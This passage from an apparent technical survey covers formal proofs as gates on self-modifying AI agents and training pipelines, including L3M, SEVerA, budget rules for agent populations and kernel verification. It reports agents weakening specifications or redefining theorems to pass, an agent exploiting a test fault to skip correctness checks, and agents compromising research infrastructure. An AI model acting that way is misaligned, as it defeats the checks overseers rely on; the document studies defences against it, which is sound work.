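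In their example, a scaffold has a rule that members of an authorised group may use the bank accounts in its memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores the details of an account. With only the first update, Bob has no account to use, and with only the second, Bob isn't authorised. With both, Bob can use the account.

To find such cases, the researchers paired updates to different parts of a scaffold (its memory, its prompts and skills, or its tools). The updates came from existing methods for improving agents, and none was designed to cause harm. For each pair and each user request, they ran four versions of the agent: with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. A pair was eligible only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do its job with either update alone. If the agent did something unsafe with both updates,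 the researchers examined its actions, including its tool calls, to confirm that the combination was responsible.

They tested triples in the same way, with eight versions of the agent for each. A triple counted as a failure only if the agent was unsafe with all three updates but safe with any two, any one or none of them. Such a failure was irreducible, because no smaller combination could explain it.

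| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe pairs | Eligible triples | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to analyse | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In total they found 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe triples, so such failures do happen without an attacker, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool, so the 22 failures there may have much the same cause. The researchers state that they are not estimating how common the problem is in deployed agents.

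Checking each update alone can't find these failures, because each update alone is safe. Checking all combinations soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent has 100 items in its memory, 100 prompts and skills, and 100 tools. Taking at most one item from each group gives 30,000 pairs and a million triples, and one new memory adds another 10,200 combinations.

Testing the complete scaffold after every update also misses some failures. A test reveals an interaction only if it activates all the parts involved, and those parts may first be active together months later, in real use. One existing method that re-evaluates the whole scaffold still let through six of the 22 AgentDojo failures.

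Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the agent while it works. Their system keeps a map of items that might interact and tracks which are active in the current decision. When all the items in a possible interaction are active, it runs a safety check before the agent can act. The system checked about a third of the agent's actions and let through two of the 22 failures. Checking every action let through one, but added about three times as much running time.

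A proof gate could have stopped Bob from using the account if it had required a proof about the whole scaffold and not just the edit. Suppose the specification allows only people whom the owner has approved to use an account. The update that adds Bob to the group passes, because there is no account yet. The gate then rejects the update that stores the account, because Bob is already in the group and could use the account without the owner's approval. If the updates arrive in the opposite order, the gate rejects the one that adds Bob.

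If the scaffold's code checks, before every use of an account, whether the owner has approved this person, a single proof covers every possible combination of memory and group, so the gate doesn't have to check each one. The agent can then keep updating both without a new proof.

Edits that are each proven safe can still be unsafe together if the gate checks their proofs against the wrong version. Suppose a scaffold checks twice that the user has confirmed a deletion. One edit removes the first check as redundant, and another removes the second for the same reason. Each edit has a valid proof when applied to the original scaffold, but together they let the agent delete files without asking. This could easily happen in systems that improve parts of a scaffold separately and merge them later, a design that Shah and Kathrotia recommend because it stops an edit to one part from breaking another.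 A gate for such a system needs a proof about the merged version.

The protection also has to be in code, because no proof can establish how the model will apply the group and its rule if they exist only in a prompt. The same limit applies to the failures in Agent Security Bench. There, the new tool gave the agent a consequential power, such as changing discounts or shutting down a system, and the researchers excluded tasks that might authorise its use. A gate could require a proof that the tool never runs without a person's recorded approval, but that proof couldn't establish that the agent will ask for approval only when the task calls for the tool, or that the person will read the request before agreeing.

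## What happens when scaffold changes must pass a proof?

Two systems from 2026 accept changes to a scaffold only after a formal check, and both papers report how this affects the agent's performance. L3M, from Amazon, lets agents write new tools for themselves but doesn't let them gain permissions that way. SEVerA, from the University of Illinois, Google and Stanford, generates whole agent programs and keeps only those that provably meet a specification.

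### Permissions as typed tokens

Amazon's researchers wrote L3M in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof language. L3M's theorems are therefore about the code that runs, rather than about a separate model of the product, as Cedar's proofs are.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or file and that the model follows them completely. L3M is meant to limit the damage even then.

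Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do. A person or a parent agent writes the grant, and the agent can't change it. When the agent starts, L3M turns the grant into tokens. A token is a value in the program that represents one permission and its limits. For example, the network token holds the list of hosts the agent may contact, and the file token holds the directories it may use.

Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs takes a token as one of its arguments. Code that leaves out a required argument doesn't compile, so a tool without a network token can't contain a request to a website. To stop a tool from making its own token, L3M allows only the module that defines a type of token to create one. A program called a linter enforces this rule in every build and rejects code that bypasses the tokens by calling the operating system directly.

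### How an agent adds a tool

Suppose an agent keeps searching a project for unfinished work by opening one file after another. It can write a short Lean program that counts the comments marked "TODO" and save the program in its own directory. The next time the agent starts, L3M makes the program available as a tool if it passes three checks.

1. The file must contain a single expression in a restricted form. L3M checks the form before compiling the file, because compiling Lean code can run it. The program may not use unsafe code, create tokens or assume any axiom beyond Lean's usual three.
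2. The program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, and the type checker confirms that it uses no others. The TODO counter declares only file reading. If it also sent the results to a website, it would not compile until it declared network access.
3. The declared operations must be ones that L3M allows in agent-written tools, which excludes running a shell. The agent must also hold tokens for all of them. An agent with no network token could write the version that contacts a website, but L3M would never offer it as a tool.

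Together these checks are meant to ensure that a new tool adds no permissions. If the agent is already allowed to contact a host, its new tools can contact that host too. The agent doesn't have to write a proof, because the type checker works automatically, and nobody has to approve the tool's code. The tool may still be useless or wrong.

### What the theorems cover

L3M's main theorems each concern one check in the running code.

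| What the theorem guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The path given to a file tool can't lead out of the agent's directories | It covers only the text of the path; L3M checks for links to other places when the tool runs |
| An agent receives tokens only for what its grant allows | The linter, not a theorem, prevents forged tokens |
| A parent's remaining budget and its children's budgets never add up to more than the parent had | It covers one round of lending, not later loans and returns |
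| An agent-written tool names only approved building blocks | It covers only the building blocks that the tool names directly |
| Under the default settings, a tool whose effects nobody can undo or has limited in advance always goes to review | The reviewer is a language model and can be wrong |
| L3M can restore a file to its exact contents before an edit | It assumes that Git, which stores the old contents, returns them unchanged |

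Eisenach and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits the permissions of an agent's descendants to those in the first agent's stored grant, with an allowance for one kind of access the grant doesn't list. A child also gets access to its parent's own branches in the shared repository. The simpler theorem, without this allowance, turned out to be false, and they kept a formal counterexample to it.

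No theorem covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the separate checks add up to a safe system. They also say there is no proof that a malicious Lean file can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. An agent can also do harm within its permissions. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a secret key and publish files can publish the key.

### What the restrictions cost

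Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works in a terminal and automatic tests grade the result. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with all its permission checks switched off. Every configuration used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and had three attempts at each task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Tokens per successful attempt |
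|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 4.4 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.7 million |
| L3M with only reversible or bounded tools | 27.0% | 7.7 million |
| The same, without agent-written tools | 24.3% | 6.2 million |

The 32.5-point difference between Claude Code and the restricted L3M has two parts. Removing the shell, which lets an agent run almost any command, accounts for 14.7 points. This is the better estimate of the restriction's effect because the scaffold is otherwise the same. The other 17.8 points separate Claude Code from L3M with a shell. Much of that difference probably comes from L3M's untuned prompts and tool descriptions. With or without a shell, L3M used far more tokens than Claude Code for about the same number of model calls, which also suggests that the scaffold contributed. But some of the 17.8 points may be an effect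 of restriction too, since Claude Code's shell could reach the network and L3M's standard shell can't.

The restricted version solved ten tasks and the version with a shell solved about 15, though these numbers are small. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the safer tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. Counting successful attempts instead of tasks, the share is a little over half (18 compared with 34). Better reversible tools might narrow the gap.

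The scaffold's restrictions caused all of these task losses, not the proofs. A scaffold with the same tools but no proof would presumably lose the same tasks. The experiment didn't include attacks, so it measured the tasks lost to the restrictions but not how much harm they prevent.

When agents could write their own tools, they solved only one additional task, although the researchers hadn't prompted them to write any. L3M also has features for comparing versions of an agent and improving its prompts, but Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gains from them. So L3M shows that an agent can extend its scaffold under a formal check, but not yet that doing so makes it much better.

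A milder option is to keep the shell and have a second model review each command. This left the success rate about the same, at 40.5% in one run and 43.2% in another, but used roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. The two models failed to agree on only 2.4% of commands, and in normal use a person would decide those cases. This keeps the shell useful, but safety depends on the reviewer's judgement.

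### Contracts around each model call

L3M's theorems only limit what the agent can reach, so they hold whatever the model writes. SEVerA also gives guarantees about an agent's output, which is harder because a language model produces part of it.

In SEVerA, a system by Banerjee and colleagues, a language model called the planner writes agent programs in a simplified version of Dafny. The user supplies a specification and a way of scoring results. Dafny's verifier must prove that a program meets the specification on every valid input. SEVerA then keeps the verified program that scores highest on a set of training tasks.

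Nobody can prove what a language model will return, so SEVerA attaches a contract to every model call. The contract is a condition that the result must satisfy. SEVerA runs each call as follows.

1. The program asks the model for an answer.
2. An ordinary piece of code checks the answer against the contract. If it passes, the program uses it.
3. If it fails, the program tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, for up to five attempts in total.
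4. If all five attempts fail, the program uses a fallback. This is a simple routine, with no model in it, that Dafny has already proved always satisfies the contract.

Statisticians call steps 1 to 3 rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates and discarding those that don't qualify. When the agent's task is to add proof hints to a Dafny program, the contract requires the result to be valid Dafny and to match the original program apart from the hints. The fallback returns the original program unchanged, which satisfies the contract because every program matches itself.

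The guarantee holds for any model weights because every result has either passed the check or come from the fallback. Retraining can make the model fail the check more often, so that the program uses the fallback more, but the results still can't break the contract. The verifier can then prove the rest of the program by assuming only that each model call satisfies its contract.

For example, in one numerical task, the agent had to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The user knew that the formula's value was at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is 1 or more. One candidate program was a straight line, ax + b, with small neural networks that set a and b to values between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected it because the networks could output 0 for both, which would put the line below the lower limit.

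Another candidate was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. When x is between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger value, so x^d ≥ x^0.8. When x is 1 or more, a larger exponent gives a larger value, so x^d ≥ x^0.5 = √x. Multiplying by a can't make the result smaller, because a is at least 1. The limit therefore holds for any a and d the networks output within these ranges. After training, they output a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

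The guarantee depends on several things that SEVerA doesn't prove. Users supply the checking functions, such as the one that compares two programs, and axioms about how those functions behave. SEVerA also translates the verified Dafny program into Python before running it and assumes the translation is correct.

Without the check and the fallback, a contract is only an assumption about the model. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use Lean to confirm that each step of an agent's workflow has what it needs from earlier steps, but they assume that the model carries out each step as described. Workflows that passed did about 12% better on average than those that failed, so the method helps find flawed plans, but it can't guarantee what the agent will do.

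### Scores, and the price of a fallback

Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the best specialised systems and with an unconstrained version of SEVerA. In the first two benchmarks in the table, the agent adds hints to Dafny programs. The next two are simulated customer-service jobs with rules about matters such as refunds. In the last, the agent writes formulas for school maths problems.

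| Benchmark | SEVerA | Best specialised system | SEVerA without constraints | How often SEVerA used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 97.0% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 89.1% | 81.6% | 79.2% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 53.6% | 42.2% | 49.4% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 52.6% | 39.4% | 44.7% | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% | 44.7% | – | 2.1% |

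SEVerA never broke its specification in these tests. The version without constraints broke it in 5% to 26% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On the maths problems, retraining the model raised SEVerA's score from 53.2% to 66.0% without causing any violations, as the theorem predicts.

The constraints also seem to have helped performance, perhaps because they kept the planner from settling on programs that cheat. The evidence is weaker in customer service, where the airline test had only about 38 tasks and SEVerA beat the version without constraints by three.

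The customer-service results also leave unclear how much the proof adds, because Agent-C, the specialised system in those tests, broke no rules either. Agent-C checks every action against the rules just before carrying it out, and SEVerA uses the same checker. When the specification concerns single actions, a check that the agent can't bypass is enough to prevent violations. The proof shows beforehand that the generated program always applies the check and always has a permitted action to fall back on when the model fails.

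The agent's fallback in those cases may be of little use. On most of the benchmarks, the fallbacks alone solved at most 5.4% of tasks. They solved 29.3% on DafnyBench, but only because some of its programs need no hints. An agent that always used the fallback would always meet its specification but would solve very few tasks on most of the benchmarks.

The contract can also require only what a simple routine can always deliver, because the fallback has to satisfy it on every input without a model's help. Users of the Dafny agent would like a guarantee that the finished program verifies, but no simple routine could provide one. Successful verification is therefore part of the score, and the contract only rules out tampering with the program.

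Whether the fallback is safe depends on the agent's task. Returning a program unchanged does no harm, but an agent that monitors a chemical plant may have no safe fallback.

Retries also add time and expense. SEVerA took 18.2 seconds per problem on HumanEvalDafny, compared with 9.8 for a single model call. Its specifications don't yet cover resource use, so an agent could satisfy every contract and still overspend. Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding limits on calls and tokens.

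### When the checker judges answers and not edits

A self-modifying system can also include a formal checker without using it to check the modifications. Li and colleagues built agents that write Lean proofs and rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures. An edited agent only has to run and return its answers in the right format. Lean checks each proof the agent produces, and the agents that solve more problems have more descendants.

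After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems kept out of the search, up from 12.7% for the first agent. The practice problems in the search became harder as the agents improved. With a fixed set, the best agent reached 32.0%. These are single runs, and a hand-designed workflow using a different model reached 99.2% on the same test.

Lean's proof checking makes the score hard to fake, but it doesn't establish anything about the edit. A new version could produce valid proofs and also delete files or waste money. To guard against this, Li and colleagues rely on a fixed program around the agents, which runs them in separate processes and forbids them from starting other processes. One agent's new proof-planning tools conflicted with this ban, and its descendant removed them.

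The agents also adapted to what the checker would accept. Successful lineages kept a shortcut that uses *native_decide*, which relies on compiled code. Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relied on compiled code, but nothing suggests that Li and colleagues' agents proved anything false this way.

### When one agent becomes several

L3M and SEVerA check one tool or program at a time. But a self-improving system may replace an agent, run several versions at once or go back to an old one, and this can multiply the agent's permissions even if every version is safe. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to 100 units and splits into two improved versions, each of which inherits its limit. Together they can spend 200 units, even though each stays within its limit.

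Their remedy is to keep the accounts outside the agents and apply one rule to the whole family:

**amount already spent + amount still available to all active versions ≤ original budget.**

Suppose the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units when it splits. The two new versions must share the remaining 70, for instance as 40 and 30. The one with 40 spends 25, and then its operator restores an older version of the code. The restored version gets at most 15 units, although the same code once had a budget of 100. The family has now spent 55 units and has 45 available, which still totals 100.

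Other permissions follow similar rules. When a new version replaces an old one, the old one loses its permissions in the same step that gives them to the new one. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions active. When someone revokes an agent's permission, all its descendants lose it too, including any copy that was offline at the time, because the system checks for revocations before every protected action.

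Like the earlier scaffold updates, permissions can be safe separately but dangerous together. One version might be allowed to read private data and another to send messages outside the company. Zhu and Wang's system therefore grants permission for complete actions, such as sending a particular kind of data to a particular destination, so that two versions can't combine their permissions to carry out a forbidden action.

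Zhu and Wang prove six theorems about these rules. One excludes self-certification, which means no agent can activate a new version of itself using only approvals it controls. Approval has to come from someone whose authority is independent of the agent, and a copy of the agent under another name doesn't count.

The theorems rest on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every important action passes through a program that checks the accounts. The researchers also built a prototype, which made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. It did so again when they repeated the cases with an agent whose editing tool the Darwin Gödel Machine had changed. The prototype doesn't verify who is making a request, which a real system would have to do. The theorems don't establish that any version's code is correct, so a gate for individual edits still has to check that.

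### Who may edit the theorem?

L3M's own source code is a Lean program, so an agent with access to the repository can change it as well as add tools. The theorems provide some protection because a change that breaks one of them does not build, but Eisenach and colleagues point out that a change that edits the theorem still builds.

Take the theorem that a child agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. An agent trying to raise its benchmark score could redefine "exceeds" to ignore network access. It could then let children contact hosts that their parents can't, and the theorem would still hold with its wording unchanged.

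*ProofPatch* demonstrates this with a small function, clamp, that moves a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit. The original takes the smaller of the number and the upper limit, then the larger of that result and the lower limit. An edit swaps the two operations. Both versions agree as long as the lower limit is below the upper one. But with a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 0, the old version turns 7 into 5 and the new one turns it into 0. Every proof in the file still passes, although five theorems now concern a different function. Two of them refer to clamp only through another definition. *ProofPatch* blocks the edit if a reviewer has locked clamp's definition, and flags all five theorems for another review.

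Assumptions need the same protection. L3M's theorem about restoring files explicitly makes the reasonable assumption that Git returns what it stored. But an agent could add the false assumption that every shell command can be undone, use it to classify the shell as reversible, and so exempt the shell from review. In SEVerA, a false axiom that any two programs match would let an agent replace the user's program with any other valid one.

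The agent must also be unable to tamper with the evaluator, as in the Infinity Machine, because a proof about permissions stays valid even if the agent has rigged the scoring.

Agents do change specifications when they have the chance. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write formal models of existing software. It reports that an agent under pressure to match recorded behaviour may weaken the invariants or alter the model until it fits. Agents can also change specifications by accident. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system for formalizing mathematics that records a fingerprint of every existing statement before an agent starts work. If any fingerprint has changed when the agent stops, the system rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original statement.

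An agent needs to write some specifications of its own, so locking everything would go too far. A proof about a large program relies on many intermediate statements about its parts, and some of the agent's first attempts at these will be wrong. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), at least two statements were unprovable because the agent had written false specifications for internal functions. The researchers then let the agent correct its own internal specifications, but kept the running code, the guarantees to the library's users and the trusted library fixed.

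A gate for scaffold changes could divide the work in the same way. The agent would control its code, its proofs and any intermediate invariants, such as "spent + reserved ≤ limit". Someone else would control the final requirement, "spent ≤ limit", and the definitions it uses, the permitted assumptions, the checker and the tests. The agent could propose changes to these but not install them.

In L3M, the separate owner of the specification and evaluation criteria could be another agent with its own grant. Eisenach and colleagues require only that this owner isn't the one optimising the system. That requirement is too weak if the optimising agent can create or instruct the other agent. Zhu and Wang's rule against self-certification is a better standard because it depends on who controls the approver.

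The owner also has to judge how much each theorem covers, and recheck this whenever a definition changes. *Pre-QED* (2026) warns that people may trust a "verified" library whose theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

Tools can keep that work manageable. *ProofPatch* simulated 12,898 review decisions on Lean's mathematics library and followed them through 229 real updates. Only 118 decisions, about 0.9%, needed another review. In 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through. But changing the version of Lean or of an outside library invalidates every earlier review of the affected files, because any statement in them might have changed meaning. An agent that upgrades its own libraries would have to wait for someone to review those files again.

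## What can be proved about a change to a training pipeline?

AI agents at the largest laboratories now help build their successors, including by changing the code that trains them. A gate can check that code but not the behaviour of the model it will produce, because the model doesn't exist yet.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. To get the 26% figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* by the Chinese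 technology site IT之家 (2026). Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. None of the measured work ran entirely without people.

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, adds that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). For longer tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people stepped in to steer the agents at least once in over half of the successful ones.

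METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating the overall effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined benchmark score (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio objects that benchmarks with automatically checkable answers are a poor guide to open-ended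 research.

Few of these figures concern changes to training itself. The 80% covers Anthropic's whole codebase, the 26% covers all kinds of model development, and METR measured finished models. OpenAI's 79% covers watching training runs, not changing them. The closest measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. None of these figures shows how often agents change a frontier model's data or rewards.

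### Faster code that computes the same thing

Anthropic's speed test relies on correctness checks, and such checks can fail. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote much faster kernels, which are small programs that each do one heavy calculation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Sakana later admitted that the agent had found a memory fault in the testing code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

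The alternative is to prove that the new kernel computes the same function as the old one. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Dubey et al., 2025) presents a tool called VOLTA that does this automatically. VOLTA has verified kernels optimised by people, compilers and language models, including matrix multiplications and several forms of attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different words.

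Proofs of this kind usually treat numbers as exact, but a chip rounds nearly every result. Faster kernels often add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Requiring a proof of identical results would therefore rule out many good kernels, so the proof obligation has to allow differences within a tolerance.

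For a sum of n products, the standard limit on the rounding error is

**nu/(1 − nu) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),**

where u is the largest relative error from rounding once. Kellison, Appel and colleagues proved limits of this type in Coq in *LAProof* (2023), and connected them to a working C program that multiplies a matrix by a vector. With 128 products in single precision, the factor is about 0.0008%. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, u is 1/256, and the factor is 100% if the kernel also keeps its running total in that format. The limit is then nearly useless. Keeping the total in single precision avoids most of the problem, and a gate could require it.

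The tolerance also has to be relative to a fixed reference kernel. If each new kernel only has to be close to the previous one, ten accepted edits could add up to ten times the permitted error. Wu and colleagues cite work on a similar problem in medicine, where successive updates to a prediction model, each "not much worse" than the last, can gradually ruin it.

### Correct gradients

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Mistakes in gradient code are hard to notice because training often still works, only less well. Suppose the error is w², so the gradient is 2w, but the code returns w. The weight still moves towards zero, but in steps half the intended size, and a test that only checks whether the error falls will pass.

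*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) presents Certigrad, a training system written in Lean, and proves that its gradients are unbiased, meaning that their average over the system's random choices equals the true gradient. An image model trained with Certigrad performed about as well as the same model trained in TensorFlow, a standard library. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the program that trained the model used ordinary rounded arithmetic.

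*TorchLean* (George et al., 2026) addresses that gap by defining neural networks in Lean together with explicit rules for single-precision rounding. A proof can then be about the arithmetic the program actually performs.

### Data, access and the evaluator

A gate can prove that no training document contains an exact copy of a test question by comparing every document with every question. Reworded questions are harder to rule out, because nobody has an exact definition of "the same question in other words". Shuo Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. The usual overlap checks missed the rewording, and the model scored about as well as GPT-4, a far larger model.

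A clean dataset also helps only if the training run used it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a cryptographic method for proving that it did. The trainer publishes a fingerprint of the data and later produces a short certificate that the stated algorithm produced the weights from that data. For an image model with 10 million parameters, producing the certificate took about 15 minutes per training step, and checking it took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, certifying ten thousand steps would take more than three months. A developer that trusts its own cluster could instead have a protected program record which data the run used, which takes far less computation but gives outsiders less assurance.

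Spending and access limits can be proved without new theory, because the proofs about budgets and permissions in L3M and Cedar concern the same kind of code. Such proofs would be useful for training pipelines. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training containers after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Anthropic uses monitors that check agents' actions before they run. In August the monitors made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. A proved access limit would still block access that a monitor wrongly allows, if the limit lists everything the agent shouldn't reach.

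A gate can check that an edit leaves the evaluator unchanged by comparing the evaluator's files byte for byte, as the Infinity Machine does. Those files also need protection while training runs. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell et al., 2011) proves that a program running on the seL4 kernel can't alter memory without permission to write there. Training clusters generally run Linux, which has no comparable proof.

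### How far proofs about neural networks reach

All these proofs are about programs that people or agents wrote. A proof that a trained model behaves well would have to be about its weights, which come from training and which few people can interpret.

Researchers do prove things about trained networks. The most common property is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, it states:

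**for every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel, the network gives x′ the same label as x.**

The verifier calculates the range of values that each artificial neuron could take over all these images. Many neurons use the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1, and the output is max(0, z) − max(0, z). The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates a range of 0 to 1 for each term, and therefore a range of −1 to 1 for the output. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

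Better verifiers track how the neurons depend on each other. If the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into cases according to whether a neuron's z is positive or negative. With k neurons whose z could have either sign, there can be 2ᵏ cases, which is about a quadrillion for 50 neurons. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

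They also verified networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. One property concerned the network's score for "no danger" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. People could state this property exactly because the inputs are physical measurements.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, had eight teams and 25 sets of benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can verify properties of some image networks with millions of parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input. The vision transformers in the competition's benchmarks have fewer than 100,000 parameters, while some open-weight language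 models have about a trillion.

Local robustness also covers only inputs close to chosen images. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) sought guarantees over all inputs. They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible inputs of just four tokens, so it would need shorter proofs. The researchers tried to shorten their proofs by using an understanding of how the network works, but found that small unexplained errors in the weights add up and weaken the guarantee.

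Rounding can also undermine a proof about a model. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents inputs that fooled networks a verifier had certified as robust. The verification assumed exact arithmetic, but the networks ran in floating point. A new kernel could cause the same problem by changing how results are rounded, even if the weights stay the same.

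### Why honesty has no proof obligation

Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would need a formula to verify. Nobody can yet write one for "the model never asserts something it believes to be false", because it would have to specify which strings of tokens are assertions and which patterns in the model's numerical weights are beliefs. The same problem arises for "the model keeps its goals", where the formula would have to specify which patterns are goals.

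One could replace honesty with something measurable, such as "the answers match this answer key", but a model could satisfy that while lying about every question not in the key. Another substitute is the reading of a detector, a small program trained to recognise deception from the model's internal activity. "The detector's reading stays below 0.1 for every input" is a precise statement, and somebody might prove it for a small enough model. That would not prove the model is honest, because whether a low reading indicates honesty is an empirical question.

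A proof about a pipeline change would also have to cover every set of weights that training might produce, for any random seed. A proof that the gradients are correct shows that each step follows the intended calculation, but not what kind of model training will produce. Statistical certificates for a training procedure are possible in principle, though each comparison takes two complete training runs. SEVerA's guarantee holds for any weights, but only for properties that a program can test in each answer, which excludes honesty.

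### A new reward and a faster kernel in one change

Suppose a laboratory is training a model to fix software bugs by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. The current reward is 1 if all the tests pass after an attempt and 0 otherwise. An agent proposes one edit that adds a bonus for partial progress and replaces the attention kernel with one that needs less memory. A gate could divide the work as follows.

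| Part of the edit | What the gate can require a proof of | What it must leave to evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel's output | It matches the reference within a stated tolerance, for all inputs in a stated range | Whether the remaining differences affect what the model learns |
| Kernel's gradients | They match the reference gradients within a tolerance | The same |
| Kernel's memory use | It writes only to its own output and always finishes | Nothing, if the proof covers the compiled code and the hardware works |
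| Reward's inputs and range | It reads only protected test results and stays between fixed limits | Whether passing the tests means that the bug is fixed |
| Reward's ranking of strategies | It prefers one strategy to another exactly when the old reward did | Which strategy training actually finds |
| Trained model | None of the above covers its honesty or goals | How it behaves, including on tasks unlike the training tasks |

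The kernel proof is a short one on paper. For each word, attention gives every earlier word i a score sᵢ and averages their vectors vᵢ:

**output = (sum of e^(sᵢ) vᵢ) / (sum of e^(sᵢ)).**

The reference kernel stores all the scores. The new one, like the widely used FlashAttention, goes through the words in blocks and keeps only the largest score so far, m; the sum ℓ of e^(sᵢ − m); and the weighted sum a of e^(sᵢ − m)vᵢ. Subtracting m keeps the numbers from becoming too large. When a block contains a larger score, m′, the kernel multiplies both ℓ and a by e^(m − m′) before adding the new terms.

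The invariant is that ℓ and a are the correct sums for all words seen so far. Multiplying e^(sᵢ − m) by e^(m − m′) gives e^(sᵢ − m′), so the old terms are correct for the new maximum and the invariant still holds after the step. At the end, a/ℓ equals the reference output because the factor e^(−m) cancels.

Suppose the agent omits the step that rescales a. If two words in separate blocks have scores 0 and ln 3 and values 10 and 2, the correct output is (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4, but the faulty kernel returns 9. If the word with the larger score comes first, the old terms need no rescaling, and the faulty kernel also returns 4. A test with inputs in that order would miss the error, but the proof would fail at the rescaling step.

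The proof uses exact arithmetic, so the gate still needs a limit on rounding error. Choosing that limit is partly guesswork, because small differences can grow. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) asked a language model the same question 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the load on the server changed the order of additions. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (Golden and colleagues, 2024) is somewhat reassuring. It measured about ten times as much rounding error from FlashAttention as from ordinary attention in a single bfloat16 pass, but estimated that this affects the weights less than low-precision training does.

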